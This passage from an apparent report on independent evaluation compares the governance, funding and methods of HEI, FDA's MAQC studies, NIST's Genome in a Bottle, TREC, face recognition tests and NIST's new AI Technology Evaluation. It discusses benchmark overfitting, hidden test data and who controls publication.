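The institute's dependence on two sponsors became a practical problem in 2025. EPA had given it $25 million for 2015 to 2020, according to EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019), and another $25 million for the next five years, according to EPA's *Health Effects Institute (2020-2025)*. The second grant ended in March 2025. The next began in September, after a five-month gap, and is worth $15 million over five years, according to HigherGov, which republishes federal award records. EPA's average yearly support for the main programme has therefore fallen from $5 million to $3 million, a 40 percent cut before inflation.

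In the year to June 2025, EPA's grants for air pollution research fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million, while industry contributions held steady at about $5.3 million. EPA's contracts for energy research more than doubled to $5.1 million, so the agency still gave more than industry in total. But that money was for a different programme and could not restore the balance in the original one. The institute spent $2.5 million more than it received, and its net assets fell to $5.9 million.

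If industry keeps giving $5.3 million a year and EPA gives $3 million, companies will supply about 64 percent of the combined amount. Their share of the main programme's funding may be lower, because some of the industry money probably comes from oil companies for energy research. The institute says on its *HEI Sponsors* page that it "typically" receives balanced funding, and it is now looking for more sponsors.

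The new grant keeps the separate committees, the outside reviewers and the free publication of results, but it also carries the current administration's priorities. The award record lists "protecting and bringing back American auto jobs" among its goals. Listing that goal doesn't change a finding, but it shows that the public sponsor can acquire an interest in the industry's success.

EPA will also no longer calculate the economic value of health benefits when it sets air pollution limits (Feldscher, 2026, *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*). The institute can still establish how many people a pollutant harms, but that finding has less influence on a rule if the regulator counts companies' costs in dollars and leaves out the value of the lives saved. Even so, the institute held a conference in April 2026 and started new research that year.

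### The five questions

The Research Committee chooses what the institute measures, after hearing from the sponsors. This is the institute's weakest protection against sponsor influence, because sponsors can decline to fund the next plan even though they cannot alter results.

University scientists and other grantees hold the data and run the studies. If the institute instead collected research from its members, carmakers would be testing their own products. For the reanalysis, even the original researchers had to let another team recalculate their results.

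Sponsors cannot delay publication, but the Review Committee can, because it must approve the revised report and the published procedure sets no deadline for its decision. The committee is more likely to delay a result than to suppress it, since its members gain nothing from suppression.

The EPA and industry fund the institute, and either can withdraw. When they contributed equal shares, neither could claim to be the main funder, though the institute still depended on both. The smaller grant weakens that protection, even though the written rules have not changed.

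Peer reviewers, auditors and anyone who can obtain the data provide outside checks. The institute appoints the reviewers and auditors itself. The people who found the software error in 2002 didn't need to be appointed, because they knew the method well enough to see what was wrong with it.

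## Genomics: the FDA's microarray comparisons and NIST's reference genomes

Krewski's team could recheck the pollution studies' calculations but could not measure the same people again in another laboratory. Geneticists can come close to doing so by dividing one large batch of RNA or DNA into many near-identical samples and sending them to rival laboratories. Two American agencies have organised consortia around such samples. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs and diagnostic tests, began leading the MicroArray Quality Control project (MAQC) in 2005. NIST leads Genome in a Bottle, which supplies human DNA with a largely known sequence. Both projects eventually compared machine-learning models from many teams, so they are closer to AI evaluation than SEMATECH or the Health Effects Institute.

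### Why gene lists disagreed

A microarray is a chip carrying tens of thousands of short DNA probes. Each probe captures RNA, the working copy a cell makes of an active gene, and its spot on the chip glows brighter as it captures more. Biologists use microarrays to compare tissues, such as healthy and diseased ones, and usually get a list of genes whose activity differs.

In the early 2000s these lists often failed to match. Shi, Jones and colleagues (2008) recount three examples in *The balance of reproducibility, sensitivity, and specificity*. One team ran identical RNA on three commercial brands of array, and only four genes appeared on all three lists. Two groups looking for genes characteristic of stem cells used the same brand and similar designs, yet their lists of roughly 200 genes each had only six in common. In a study of toxic effects on nerves, two brands produced lists of 138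 and 425 genes with 11 in common. The journalist Jeffrey Perkel writes in *In Search of Microarray Standards* that a run of highly critical papers of this kind prompted the MAQC project.

Other results were more encouraging. *Review of the literature examining the correlation among DNA microarray technologies* describes a comparison of ten laboratories and three kinds of array. The best laboratories agreed well on relative measurements, and the choice of laboratory could matter more than the choice of array. It was therefore unclear whether disagreements between results came from the arrays, the laboratories or the statistics.

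Drug companies had begun to send microarray data to the FDA. When the agency repeated the companies' analyses, "even the slightest change in the statistical methods" could lead to substantially different results, which in turn led to different biological interpretations (Xu, Thakkar and colleagues, 2016, *The FDA's Experience with Emerging Genomics Technologies*).

### The first phase: the same RNA in every laboratory

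The project began with two commercial samples, a human reference mixture (A) and RNA from human brain (B). It also mixed them, using three parts A to one part B for sample C and the reverse for sample D. Nobody knew the true activity of any gene in A or B, but the project could check its measurements against the known mixing ratios. If a gene measures 100 in A and 500 in B, it should measure about 200 in C and 400 in D.

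More than 130 scientists from 51 organisations took part, using six kinds of commercial array and one that an institution had developed, according to the *Proceedings of the First International Conference on Toxicogenomics Integrated with Environmental Sciences*. The organisations included the array makers, according to Technology Networks' *Affymetrix Participates in Study to Advance MicroArray Technology Towards Widespread Clinical Use*. Three laboratories generally tested each kind of array and measured each sample five times. The project compared 12,091 genes common to the main commercial arrays and checked several hundred of them with TaqMan, a more established technique.

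The results, published in September 2006, were much better than the earlier papers had suggested. Shi and colleagues report how much gene lists overlapped when scientists ranked genes by fold change, meaning how many times more active a gene is in one sample than in another. For most brands, lists from two laboratories using the same brand shared about 90 percent of their genes, even when the lists contained only 20 genes. Lists from different brands shared 70 to 85 percent. Lists from arrays and TaqMan shared 80 to 85 percent after analysts dropped genes too faint to detect.

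*A sequence oriented comparison of gene expression measurements*, published the same year, similarly found that laboratories agreed better when they used the same kind of array, and that agreement was good for very active genes but variable for less active ones.

The project also published its data, so outsiders could look for faults. Klebanov and Yakovlev analysed measurements from six laboratories that used Affymetrix arrays in *How high is the level of technical noise in microarray data?* In five of the laboratories, repeated measurements of the same sample had an average standard deviation of 0.11 on a logarithmic scale. The figure for 88 leukaemia patients was 0.62, so most of the variation between patients was probably real. The sixth laboratory's figure was 0.67, which pointed to a problem at that site. Klebanov and Yakovlev had criticised the project's statistics elsewhere, which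 makes their favourable finding about the arrays more persuasive.

### Did the choice of statistic favour agreement?

The high percentages depended on ranking genes by fold change. Many biologists instead ranked them by p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large by chance if the gene's activity were the same in both samples. When the same data were ranked by p-value, two laboratories using the same brand shared only 20 to 40 percent of the genes on lists of up to 100. The project recommended ranking by fold change and using a loose p-value limit to remove the least certain genes.

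Chen, Hsueh and colleagues objected in *Reproducibility of microarray data* (2007) that overlap between gene lists is a poor measure of quality. Their group included scientists at the FDA research centre that led the project. They compared the top 100 genes from two brands and found 14 in common when they ranked by p-value and 64 when they ranked by fold change. Under both rankings, the genes that appeared on only one list did differ between the samples, so low overlap did not mean that the lists were wrong. Lists can also overlap without being right, since two lists that include every gene overlap completely.

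They made a similar point about correlation, another of the project's measures. Some genes were a thousand times more active in one sample than in the other. With differences that large, two brands can correlate strongly overall and still disagree about many individual genes. Chen and colleagues found that 30 percent of genes showed a pattern across the four samples that was inconsistent between brands.

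Their last objection matters most to a regulator. Even if a drug has no effect, some genes will rank highest by fold change through chance, and every gene on the resulting list may be a false positive. The project had compared two very different tissues, so its data could not show how often its recommended method would produce such false positives.

Liang (2007) published another critical letter, *MAQC papers over the cracks*, and declared an interest as co-founder of a company whose products competed with microarrays. The other side had commercial interests too, since employees of several array makers co-wrote Shi and colleagues' defence.

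That defence rests on how the p-value behaves in small experiments. The usual test divides the measured difference by an estimate of its random error:

t = d / (s√(2/n))

Here d is the difference between the two samples on a logarithmic scale, s is the estimated scatter of repeated measurements, and n is the number of measurements of each sample. A larger t gives a smaller p-value. With only five measurements per sample, s is very uncertain, and t varies with it.

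Shi and colleagues gave the example of a gene that is truly four times more active in one sample than in another, with scatter typical of the project's data. If laboratories repeated the experiment, most would measure a fold change between 3.5 and 4.5. Their t values, however, would range from about 9 to 37, corresponding to p-values from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 10 billion. Ranked by p-value, the gene could be near the top of one laboratory's list and far down another's, even though both had measured it well.

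They also simulated experiments with known answers. Lists ranked by p-value contained almost no false positives but matched one another poorly. Fold change alone produced many false positives when the real differences were small, but adding a p-value limit removed most of these errors. Shi and colleagues acknowledged that small changes can be biologically important and that a fold-change limit may miss them. Fan, Shi and colleagues (2009) report in *Investigation of reproducibility of differentially expressed genes in DNA microarrays* that fold-change ranking also gave more reproducible lists in the project's rat study, where the samples came from different animals.

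Both sides were partly right. The project showed that good laboratories measure the size of a difference consistently, but not that a reproducible gene list is correct. Its leaders had favoured fold change from the start. Before the project, Shi had reanalysed the data behind the four-gene result and found much better agreement when ranking genes by fold change. So they did not search for a flattering statistic after seeing the new results, but they weren't neutral about the alternatives. Samples A and B also made the test easy. When the project compared C with D, where no gene differed more than about threefold, the gene lists overlapped much less under either ranking.

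### The second phase: 30,000 models and hidden answers

By the project's second phase, companies were also sending the FDA models that used gene activity to predict a medical outcome, such as whether a cancer would return. *The MicroArray Quality Control (MAQC)-II study of common practices* (2010) reports that 36 teams from companies, universities and government built more than 30,000 such models. They used six data sets and tried to predict 13 outcomes.

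Nine outcomes were medical or toxicological, such as whether a chemical damages rats' livers or whether a patient with multiple myeloma survives for two years. The other four were controls. Two were the patient's sex, which is easy to predict from gene activity, and two were random labels, which no model can predict. A team that did badly on sex, or well on the random labels, had probably made a mistake. The teams saw the outcomes only as code letters, and only the project leader knew which were controls.

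Each team first wrote a plan for its analysis. At least two other participants and a group of statisticians from the FDA and industry reviewed the plan, but the team did not have to take their advice. The teams then trained their models and submitted final versions that they could not change. The project released the validation data, without the answers, only after it had received these models. To imitate medical practice, the validation data came from later samples than the training data. Finally, the teams swapped the two sets and repeated the process to see whether their results depended on which samples they had trained on.

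The study scored models mainly by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect prediction, 0 for random guessing and −1 for answers that are always wrong. Accuracy can mislead when one outcome is much more common than the other. In one training set, 216 of 238 children with neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer, had the same outcome. A model that predicted that outcome for every child would be 91 percent accurate, but its Matthews coefficient would be 0.

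The outcome a model had to predict accounted for more than 65 percent of the variation in scores, and no other single factor accounted for as much as 8 percent. The models that teams nominated as their best had a median score of 0.97 for predicting the sex of neuroblastoma patients and 0.13 for predicting the survival of myeloma patients. Scores for the random labels were close to zero, as they should have been.

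Skill also mattered. Among the 17 teams that attempted every outcome, average scores ranged from 0.26 to 0.53, excluding the outcomes with random labels. The best teams were mostly experienced groups from industry, and the worst were mostly graduate students or less experienced researchers. The choice of algorithm mattered less, and simple methods often did as well as complicated ones. Four teams that used the same algorithm got noticeably different results, partly because one had fixed a setting that another had varied. Much of the difference came from how people used the algorithms, which a ranking of algorithms would have missed.

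Teams could estimate their models' performance fairly well from the training data alone. Across 18,060 models, the correlation between a team's own estimate and the blind result was 0.84. But the estimates were usually too high, and some teams' were far too high because they had chosen genes or checked their models in a biased way.

The controls also exposed mistakes in the data used to score the models. The models consistently predicted the opposite of the sex on file for eight neuroblastoma patients. The researchers checked the clinical records and found that the sex on file was wrong for three of them.

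The study has limits as a comparison of methods. Volunteer teams chose their own methods, so differences between algorithms may reflect differences between the teams that used them. Teams also could not reconstruct every decision they had made, despite filling in a standard description of each model. For some medically important outcomes, gene activity did not seem to predict much better than the clinical information doctors already had, so a model could do well in the comparison and still be of little use to a doctor.

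The project released its data as a benchmark for later researchers, but *The top-scoring 'N' algorithm*, which used the data, reported that only five of the six sets were available for download. The 2010 study warned about reusing validation data, because a developer who changes a model after seeing its validation score and then tests it on the same data has made that data part of the training. The study called for rules to penalise this practice but left others to write them.

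### How NIST builds a reference genome

Most sequencing machines read a person's DNA in fragments. Software then matches each fragment to its place on a standard human sequence and lists where the person's DNA differs, a step called variant calling. Different programs can produce different lists from the same fragments, and a missed or false variant can lead to a wrong diagnosis.

Genome in a Bottle provides DNA from people whose genetic variants it has already identified. Its most useful samples for testing come from a family of Ashkenazi Jewish ancestry, a son labelled HG002 and his parents, HG003 and HG004. NIST extracts the DNA from one large batch of each person's cells and supplies it as a reference material. The family gave unusually broad consent, which allows companies to redistribute the material commercially.

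The consortium cannot look up the true sequence, so it infers the sequence from methods that tend to make different mistakes. Standard short-read machines produce accurate fragments of about 150 letters, but the genome contains many near-identical stretches, and a fragment that short may fit several of them. Long reads of 13,000 letters or more can often span the whole stretch, but some long-read machines frequently miscount inserted or missing letters. The consortium records an answer where the results agree or where it can explain why one method went wrong, and it leaves unresolved regions out of the benchmark.

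The remaining parts are the "high-confidence regions", and a method's errors elsewhere do not count against it. Version 3.2 of the benchmark covered 85 percent of the son's genome. It left out most long duplicated stretches and a highly variable group of immune genes called the major histocompatibility complex. Version 4.2 added long reads and linked reads (short fragments tagged to show they came from the same longer piece) and raised coverage to 92 percent. It still covers only places where the person's DNA is similar in structure to the standard sequence, according to *Benchmarking challenging small variants with linked and long reads*. The omitted regions are mostly the hardest to read, so a high score overstates how well a method reads a whole genome.

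A method's score combines two measures. Precision is the share of its reported variants that are real, and recall is the share of real variants that it finds. Suppose the high-confidence regions contain 1,000 real variants, and a program reports 990, of which 970 are correct. Its precision is 970/990, or 98.0 percent, and its recall is 970/1,000, or 97.0 percent. The usual summary, called F1, is

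F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which here gives 97.5 percent, so the error rate (1 − F1) is 2.5 percent.

Now suppose the consortium adds a difficult region with 100 real variants. The program reports 100 variants there, but only 60 are correct. Across both regions, precision falls to 1,030/1,090, or 94.5 percent, recall falls to 1,030/1,100, or 93.6 percent, and F1 falls to 94.1 percent. The error rate has more than doubled, to 5.9 percent, although the program has not changed.

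### The truth challenges

In 2016, the FDA and Genome in a Bottle held a Truth Challenge on precisionFDA, the FDA's online platform. Participants identified genetic variants in two people. The answers for one person were already public, but those for the other, HG002, were not, which made this the first blind test of its kind. The challenge used version 3.2 of the Genome in a Bottle benchmark, so it covered only the easier regions of the genome.

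A second challenge followed in 2020, with 20 teams and 64 entries. Olson, Wagner and colleagues (2022) rescored the 2016 winners' entries against version 4.2 of the benchmark in *PrecisionFDA Truth Challenge V2*. The entries' error rates for single-letter variants rose as much as tenfold. Several of the new entries did better than the old winners on this harder benchmark, even with less sequencing data, so the field had improved.

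The 2020 entries show the same gap between easy and hard regions. Three teams tied for the best overall F1, 99.9 percent. The best entry using only short reads scored 99.7 percent overall but 96.9 percent in regions that are difficult to map, so its error rate was about ten times higher there. Two other entries had almost the same overall score for single-letter variants, 99.64 and 99.57 percent, but their performance differed more than a hundredfold in some kinds of region. A laboratory looking for variants in one difficult gene needs the score for that kind of region, because it could easily choose the wrong program from the overall ranking.

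### Tuning to a public reference

A public benchmark helps developers find errors, but they can also fit their programs to it. This risk is greater with machine learning, because developers use the reference genomes as training data. A program may then learn peculiarities of one person's DNA, or of the sequencing runs that read it, that don't apply to other patients.

In 2020 the new answers for the son were public, but the organisers withheld those for his parents. Olson and colleagues divided each program's error rate on the parents by its error rate on the son. A ratio well above 1 suggests overfitting, or tuning to the son's genome. For most short-read entries the ratio was close to 1, with a median of 1.06, although one reached 4.38. The best-performing entries had higher ratios, and they all used machine learning with long reads or a combination of technologies. Olson and colleagues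 concluded that there was probably some overfitting.

The organisers could not measure overfitting cleanly, because the sequencing data for the three people also differed. Entries using Oxford Nanopore, a long-read technology, even did better on the parents than on the son, probably because the parents' DNA had been read 85 times over and the son's only 47. The parents were also a weak test of overfitting. The son inherited his DNA from them, so a program tuned to his genome was partly tuned to theirs, and older answers for the easier parts of their genomes were already public. Unrelated people would have made a better test, but the organisers would have had to wait a year or more for benchmarks of a Chinese family.

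Training on a different person reduces the problem. *NanoCaller for accurate detection of SNPs and indels in difficult-to-map regions* describes a model that was trained on HG001, who is not part of this family, and entered in the challenge in combination with two other programs. The organisers withheld the parents' new answers until the challenge had closed. Those answers are now public, so they cannot serve as a hidden test again.

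Researchers continued to use the public answers anyway. *Short-read aligner performance in germline variant identification* tested programs on the son's genome, HG002, using version 4.2.1 of the benchmark. Scientists have since assembled his genome almost completely, and the consortium has used that assembly for newer benchmarks that cover regions the 2020 challenge could not score. The wider coverage makes the test more valid, but the answers are still public, so a developer who has trained on HG002 still needs to be tested on someone else's genome.

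### The two consortia on the five questions

| | MAQC | Genome in a Bottle and the truth challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses what is measured? | The FDA-led project, with companies among its members | NIST and its consortium choose the genomes and regions, and an international genomics alliance helped set the scoring rules |
| Who holds and runs the test? | Laboratories tested shared samples. In the second phase, the project held the answers and teams ran their own models | The organisers held the new answers and scored the entries, and teams ran their own programs |
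| Who can delay publication? | The FDA, EPA and National Institutes of Health approved the 2010 paper before publication | Teams could stay out of the published paper, but the organisers released every entry |
| Who pays? | Partly the FDA, with members donating time and materials | NIST characterises the DNA, the FDA provides the platform, and teams do their own analysis |
| Who outside checks the result? | Anyone could reanalyse the public data, and critics did | Anyone can obtain the DNA, sequence it again or rescore the entries |

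Companies had more influence over MAQC, where array makers helped plan and write up a study of their own products. Open data partly made up for this, because Chen and colleagues could show without anyone's permission that a different statistic gave less favorable results. Outsiders have checked the truth challenges in the same way. The developers of *vcfdist*, a program for scoring variant calls, used all 64 entries from 2020 to test the scoring method.

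Neither consortium could fully control how participants ran the test. Both gave teams the raw test data and hid only the answers, as NIST does in its tests of search engines. NIST's face recognition tests are better protected, because NIST runs the developers' software itself on data no participant sees. Teams in the truth challenges could also keep their methods private. Five of the 20 teams stayed out of the 2022 paper, and many of the published descriptions were too brief to reproduce the work from. The organisers accepted this because stricter rules would have meant fewer entries.

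### What the samples and the regulator contributed

Shared samples let the consortia separate measurement errors from differences between patients. MAQC's third phase tested RNA sequencing, a newer way of measuring RNA. No gene should appear to differ when different laboratories sequence the same sample, but Xu and colleagues report that as many as 10,000 did. Without shared samples, the FDA scientists could have mistaken these errors for biological differences. Comparisons between two samples were much more consistent across laboratories, so the scientists learned to trust relative measurements over absolute ones.

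The FDA also gave companies a reason to take part, because it would review their data whether or not they joined. MAQC's first phase contributed to the agency's guidance on submitting such data, so participating companies could influence the standards they would later face and prepare for them. The agency had reason to want a clear answer, since companies' analyses might mislead it, but it wasn't wholly disinterested. Xu and colleagues note that a new technology can take 15 to 20 years to become useful in regulation, and that the FDA wanted to shorten this time. An agency in that position may prefer to hear that the technology works, which makes it more important that its own scientists could publish their disagreement.

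Publishing everything about the reference RNA does little harm to later tests of microarrays, because a microarray cannot learn it. A trained variant caller, however, can learn HG002's genome, so a good score on it proves less as developers use it more widely. AI models score lower on new questions in the style of GSM8K than on GSM8K itself, which suggests that they can also learn a test.

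## NIST's own tests of search engines and face recognition

A developer can't train on test data it never receives. NIST applies this principle fully in its face recognition tests and partly in its search engine tests. In both, companies supply the systems and a public agency owns the test, which makes these programmes the main alternative to a consortium.

### The Text REtrieval Conference

In the late 1980s Gerard Salton urged the search company DIALOG to adopt some of the statistical methods he had pioneered for ranking documents. DIALOG was reluctant because nobody had evaluated them on a large collection. *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST’s Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010) reports that the largest collection in common use held about 12,000 documents. In 1991 Donna Harman of NIST built a collection of about 750,000 documents for DARPA, then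 persuaded the agency to share it and fund a workshop. About 25 organisations took part in the first Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) in 1992, and NIST has run it every year since.

A test collection consists of documents, queries and relevance judgements, which record the documents that answer each query. The judgements are the hard part, because nobody can read 750,000 documents for every query. TREC therefore uses pooling, a method the British researcher Karen Spärck Jones proposed in the 1970s.

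1. NIST releases the documents and later the queries. Participants run their own systems and return a ranked list of documents for each query, usually within six to eight weeks.
2. NIST merges the top of every list, for example the first 100 documents, into one pool.
3. Assessors, many of them former intelligence analysts, read the pool and mark the relevant documents.
4. NIST scores every list against these judgements.

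If 40 systems each contribute 100 documents, the assessors read at most 4,000 per query, and fewer where the lists overlap. The usual score is higher when a system puts relevant documents near the top. Suppose a query has three relevant documents, and a system ranks them first, third and sixth. The share of documents that are relevant, counting from the top down to each of those ranks, is 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, and the average of the three is 0.72. NIST then averages this figure over all the queries.

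Pooling can underrate later systems, because scoring normally treats unread documents as irrelevant, even good ones that none of the original systems found. *NeuCLIRBench* (2025), a collection built from recent TREC tasks in several languages, took at least 20 documents from every entry and based its main score on the first 20 results. Every result counted in that score was therefore judged for the original entries, but some results from a later system may not have been.

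Participants help choose the yearly tasks, known as tracks, which have included spam, legal records and genomics. A university or other organisation usually proposes a track, and a committee from government, industry and academia chooses among the proposals. According to NIST's *Call for Track Proposals for TREC 2027* (2026), the choice depends partly on the "interests of the participants and sponsors". Companies therefore have some say over the agenda, but they made up only a third of participating organisations between 1992 and 2008, while universities made up just over half.

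TREC is precompetitive by design. NIST's *TREC Statement on Product Testing and Advertising* says that a company may enter a research prototype instead of its product, or deliberately weaken one part of a system to study another. NIST's *Agreement Concerning Dissemination of TREC Results*, which every participant signs, bans advertisements and national press releases about the results and bars participants from comparing themselves with other named teams on individual tests. NIST can exclude anyone who breaks these rules. The rules make it safer to try a risky idea in front of competitors, but they make TREC a poor guide for someone choosing a search engine.

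Chris Buckley and two colleagues ran later search systems on the original 1992 collection and found that most had improved significantly by 1997. Using the old collection ruled out easier tasks as the explanation, but its answers were public by then, and developers may have tuned their systems to them. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, credited TREC with having "revitalized research on information retrieval". He also told Rowe and colleagues that TREC had mattered less to web search since the early 2000s, because its collections had not kept up with those of the search companies.

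Human judging is expensive, and NIST cannot always supply enough of it. For a 2025 track on predicting which language models can answer a question, the organisers had planned for NIST's assessors to label the models' answers. Instead, NIST wrote correct answers to 37 of the 50 questions, and OpenAI's GPT-5 graded the models against them, according to the *Overview of the TREC 2025 Million Large Language Models track* (2026). The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) reports that the best automatic judges of relevance in another track that year matched human assessors' judgments only 30 to 34 percent of the time. GPT-5's task was easier because it was given the correct answers, but a public test still loses some of its independence when it relies on one company's model for grading.

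### What TREC was worth

NIST commissioned the 2010 study from RTI International, a research institute. Its authors included Albert Link, who had also estimated SEMATECH's returns. They estimated that TREC produced between $3.35 and $5.07 in benefits for every dollar spent up to 2009.

Researchers struggled to say what they would have done without TREC, so the study had them play a bidding game. The survey offered each respondent a sum, Y, and asked whether TREC had been worth at least that much to their organisation's research:

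Y = (M + N × R × V × P) × X

M is the fee for joining a consortium that supplies language data, which is $20,000 for universities and $200,000 for companies. N is the number of search researchers in the organisation, R is the share whose work the respondent knew, V is the yearly cost of one researcher (about $146,000), and X is the number of years the organisation had used TREC. P started at 50 percent. A "yes" raised it to 70 percent, a "no" lowered it to 25 percent, and the questions continued until the answer changed. Someone answering for all ten researchers at a company that had used TREC for five years would first see a figure of about $4.7 million.

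An opening bid that large may bias answers towards it, as Rowe and colleagues acknowledge. After discounting, the respondents' valuations came to $53.3 million and the costs to $15.9 million, which gives the ratio of 3.35. The higher ratio assumes that organisations that didn't respond gained as much per research dollar as those that did. That is doubtful, because the study recruited through the mailing lists of TREC and of the main society for search research, and 77 of its 93 American respondents had attended a TREC workshop. The study also assumed that nobody else would have built anything similar in 18 years, and it left out the cost of participants' time, partly because some respondents had probably subtracted it already.

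Rowe and colleagues also calculated that without TREC, Americans would have spent up to 3.15 billion more hours on web searches between 1999 and 2009. This figure is even less certain, because it rests on researchers' guesses about how much faster search had become and how much of the credit TREC deserved (32 percent, on average). The study sensibly left it out of the return. But TREC cost so little that the benefits could be a third of the lower estimate and still exceed the costs.

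### Face recognition: sealed software and hidden photographs

NIST controls its face recognition tests much more tightly. Its Face Recognition Vendor Test became continuous in 2017 and has since been renamed. A developer writes software to NIST's specification and submits a compiled copy, which doesn't reveal how the software works. NIST runs the software on its own computers, using photographs the developer never sees, and publishes the error rates under the developer's name. Entry is free and open to developers from any country.

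The arrangement lets the company keep its code private and NIST keep the photographs private. NIST could hardly release the photographs anyway, because they come from sources such as visa applications and police files.

Face recognition software compares two photographs and scores their similarity. If the score is above a threshold, the software declares a match. A false match occurs when the software matches photographs of two different people, and a false non-match occurs when it fails to match two photographs of the same person. A false match may let an impostor through a border gate or lead police to suspect an innocent person.

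In December 2019 Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka of NIST published *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3*, a study of how face recognition errors vary with race, sex and age. They tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, depending on the algorithm. With a hundredfold difference, an algorithm that wrongly matches one pair in 10,000 in one group would wrongly match one pair in 100 in another. False non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3.

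For immigration photographs, false matches were most common among people from East Asia and from West and East Africa, and least common among Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms developed in China did well on East Asian faces, so the pattern was probably due in part to the photographs used to train the algorithms. Women had more false matches than men, though this difference was smaller than the difference between races. Some of the most accurate algorithms for searching a large database showed little difference between groups, so large disparities were avoidable.

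A consortium of these 99 developers, even though they were rivals, would probably not have chosen to publish this study, because most of them did badly in it. NIST needed only their software, which they had already submitted to compete on accuracy.

The study gave critics of face recognition official evidence of unequal errors, but it also gave the industry evidence that the best products largely avoided them. NIST officials testified about it to Congress in early 2020. NIST now reports demographic differences regularly, so a developer can no longer rely on good average accuracy. The study's effect on the use of the technology is less clear. Amazon, IBM and Microsoft restricted sales to the police in June 2020, but they did so during the protests over the murder of George Floyd.

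### What a sealed test can miss

Most of the photographs in the 2019 study were fairly standard portraits, and none came from surveillance video or social media. An algorithm's error rate on visa photographs doesn't predict its error rate on a blurred frame from a shop camera, which may be all a detective has. For some of the photographs, the researchers also had to use country of birth as a stand-in for race.

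Companies can choose not to submit their products to NIST's tests. Amazon sold face recognition to police forces but had not submitted it, so the largest study of the subject had no result for one of the most controversial products. When NIST publishes the names of participants, customers can at least see that a company is missing and ask about it.

A submitted algorithm also differs from an installed system, which includes cameras, a threshold chosen by someone, staff who interpret the matches, and later updates that NIST may never have tested. TREC avoids misleading buyers by banning advertisements, whereas face recognition companies commonly advertise their NIST rankings. *MS MARCO* (2021), a paper on how to run comparisons of search systems, argues that the goal of these comparisons "is not simply to identify which run is “best”" but to find methods that work in many settings. When the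 leading algorithms differ by a small fraction of a percent, a buyer can infer little from first place on one set of photographs about performance on another.

Sequestering the data doesn't fully prevent tuning either, because a developer who enters repeatedly can adjust its software to its scores. MAQC's researchers warned of the same problem with reused validation data. Limiting how often a company may enter slows this tuning, and testing on new photographs removes the advantage gained from it.

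### The AI Technology Evaluation

NIST announced a similar service for general AI models on 27 July 2026, as Bennet (2026) reported in *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*. The service, called the AI Technology Evaluation, measures how well models perform specific tasks. A separate NIST centre tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities. According to the road map (NIST, 2026), NIST will accept datasets from "data providers" and models from "model providers", and anyone who accepts the rules may take part. Data providers learn how leading models perform on their own problem, and model providers learn how their models compare with others on data that nobody has trained on.

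The first three tests all ask a model to interpret images.

- A quantum dot is a tiny semiconductor structure that can trap single electrons. The model sees part of a measurement and gives the probabilities that it shows no dot, one dot or two. Four experts independently checked the labels, according to the specification by NIST (2026).
- In the genomics test, the model sees a picture of sequencing data and decides whether a list of variants is entirely correct. NIST (2026) drew the pictures from difficult regions of the genome, the regions that its early reference genomes mostly left out.
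- The public safety test shows three frames from a video and asks whether an emergency is taking place. NIST (2026) used scripted videos, mostly filmed from a distance, so the test may not predict how models handle real emergencies.

By mid-August 2026, when the evaluation period had just begun, NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed only an unnamed "Example Model 1", which the *AITE Overview* describes as an open-source model released in autumn 2025. Lower scores are better in all three tests. The last column gives the score a program would get by ignoring the images and always giving the same answer.

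| Test | Number of trials | Example model's score | Score for a fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | 641 | 0.27 | 0.22 or less |
| Genome variants | 10,000 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Public safety | 3,000 | 0.07 | 1.00 |

The fixed answer for quantum dots assigns one third to each possibility. If the correct label is (1, 0, 0), the mean squared error is ((2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)²)/3, or 0.22. The model did worse than a fixed answer on the first two tests, by more than the margin of error. This suggests that the tests are not trivial, although results from an old open-source model don't show what the best current models can do.

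The public safety score depends on a debatable choice. NIST set the cost of a false alarm at 20 times the cost of a miss and assumed that emergencies occur in 1 percent of cases. The score is therefore

miss rate + 1,980 × false alarm rate

A single false alarm in 3,000 trials would add at least 0.66 to the score, so a score of 0.07 means the model raised no false alarms and missed about 7 percent of the emergencies. NIST counts false alarms because each one makes a dispatcher look at images for nothing. Many dispatchers would surely accept 20 wasted looks to avoid missing one fire. A government-owned test still requires someone to judge how to weigh false alarms against missed emergencies, but NIST publishes the formula, so anyone can object to it.

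NIST reports a margin of error with each score, which few AI benchmarks do. It warns readers in its *FAQs* not to expect results on these tasks to carry over to new ones. It hopes eventually to have hundreds of tests, but the first phase will add very few.

Two problems could grow with the programme. First, an organisation that supplied both a dataset and a model would know the answers to its own model's test, so NIST needs a rule for that case. Second, face recognition companies can hand over their software, but a leading AI model is its owner's most valuable secret and needs a great deal of computing power. If the owner insists on running the model on its own servers, NIST must send it the questions and rely on its promise not to keep them.

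### The five questions

NIST decides what the face recognition tests measure, and it did not need the developers' consent to study race. Participants have more influence over TREC, through its committee and by proposing tracks. In the AI Technology Evaluation, outside data providers will propose much of the content and NIST will choose among them, so the mix of tests will depend partly on who volunteers data.

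NIST itself holds the photographs and runs the face recognition software. TREC participants run their own systems, which is tolerable for research because they have less to gain from cheating when they are banned from advertising their results.

Companies have little power over publication once they have entered. NIST posts the results of every system submitted to the AI Technology Evaluation, with the name of the organisation that submitted it. A company's main way to prevent publication is not to enter. NIST's superiors in government could also delay an awkward report, and sealed data would make it hard for anyone else to produce a substitute.

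Public money pays for most of this work. The Defense Department co-sponsors TREC, and intelligence agencies have contributed. Agencies that use face recognition have supported those tests too, so some of NIST's sponsors have an interest in the results, though the 2019 study was unlikely to please an agency that wanted to expand its use of the technology. Public funding can also run short. NIST has told people proposing TREC tracks for 2027 that it cannot predict its resources for human assessment.

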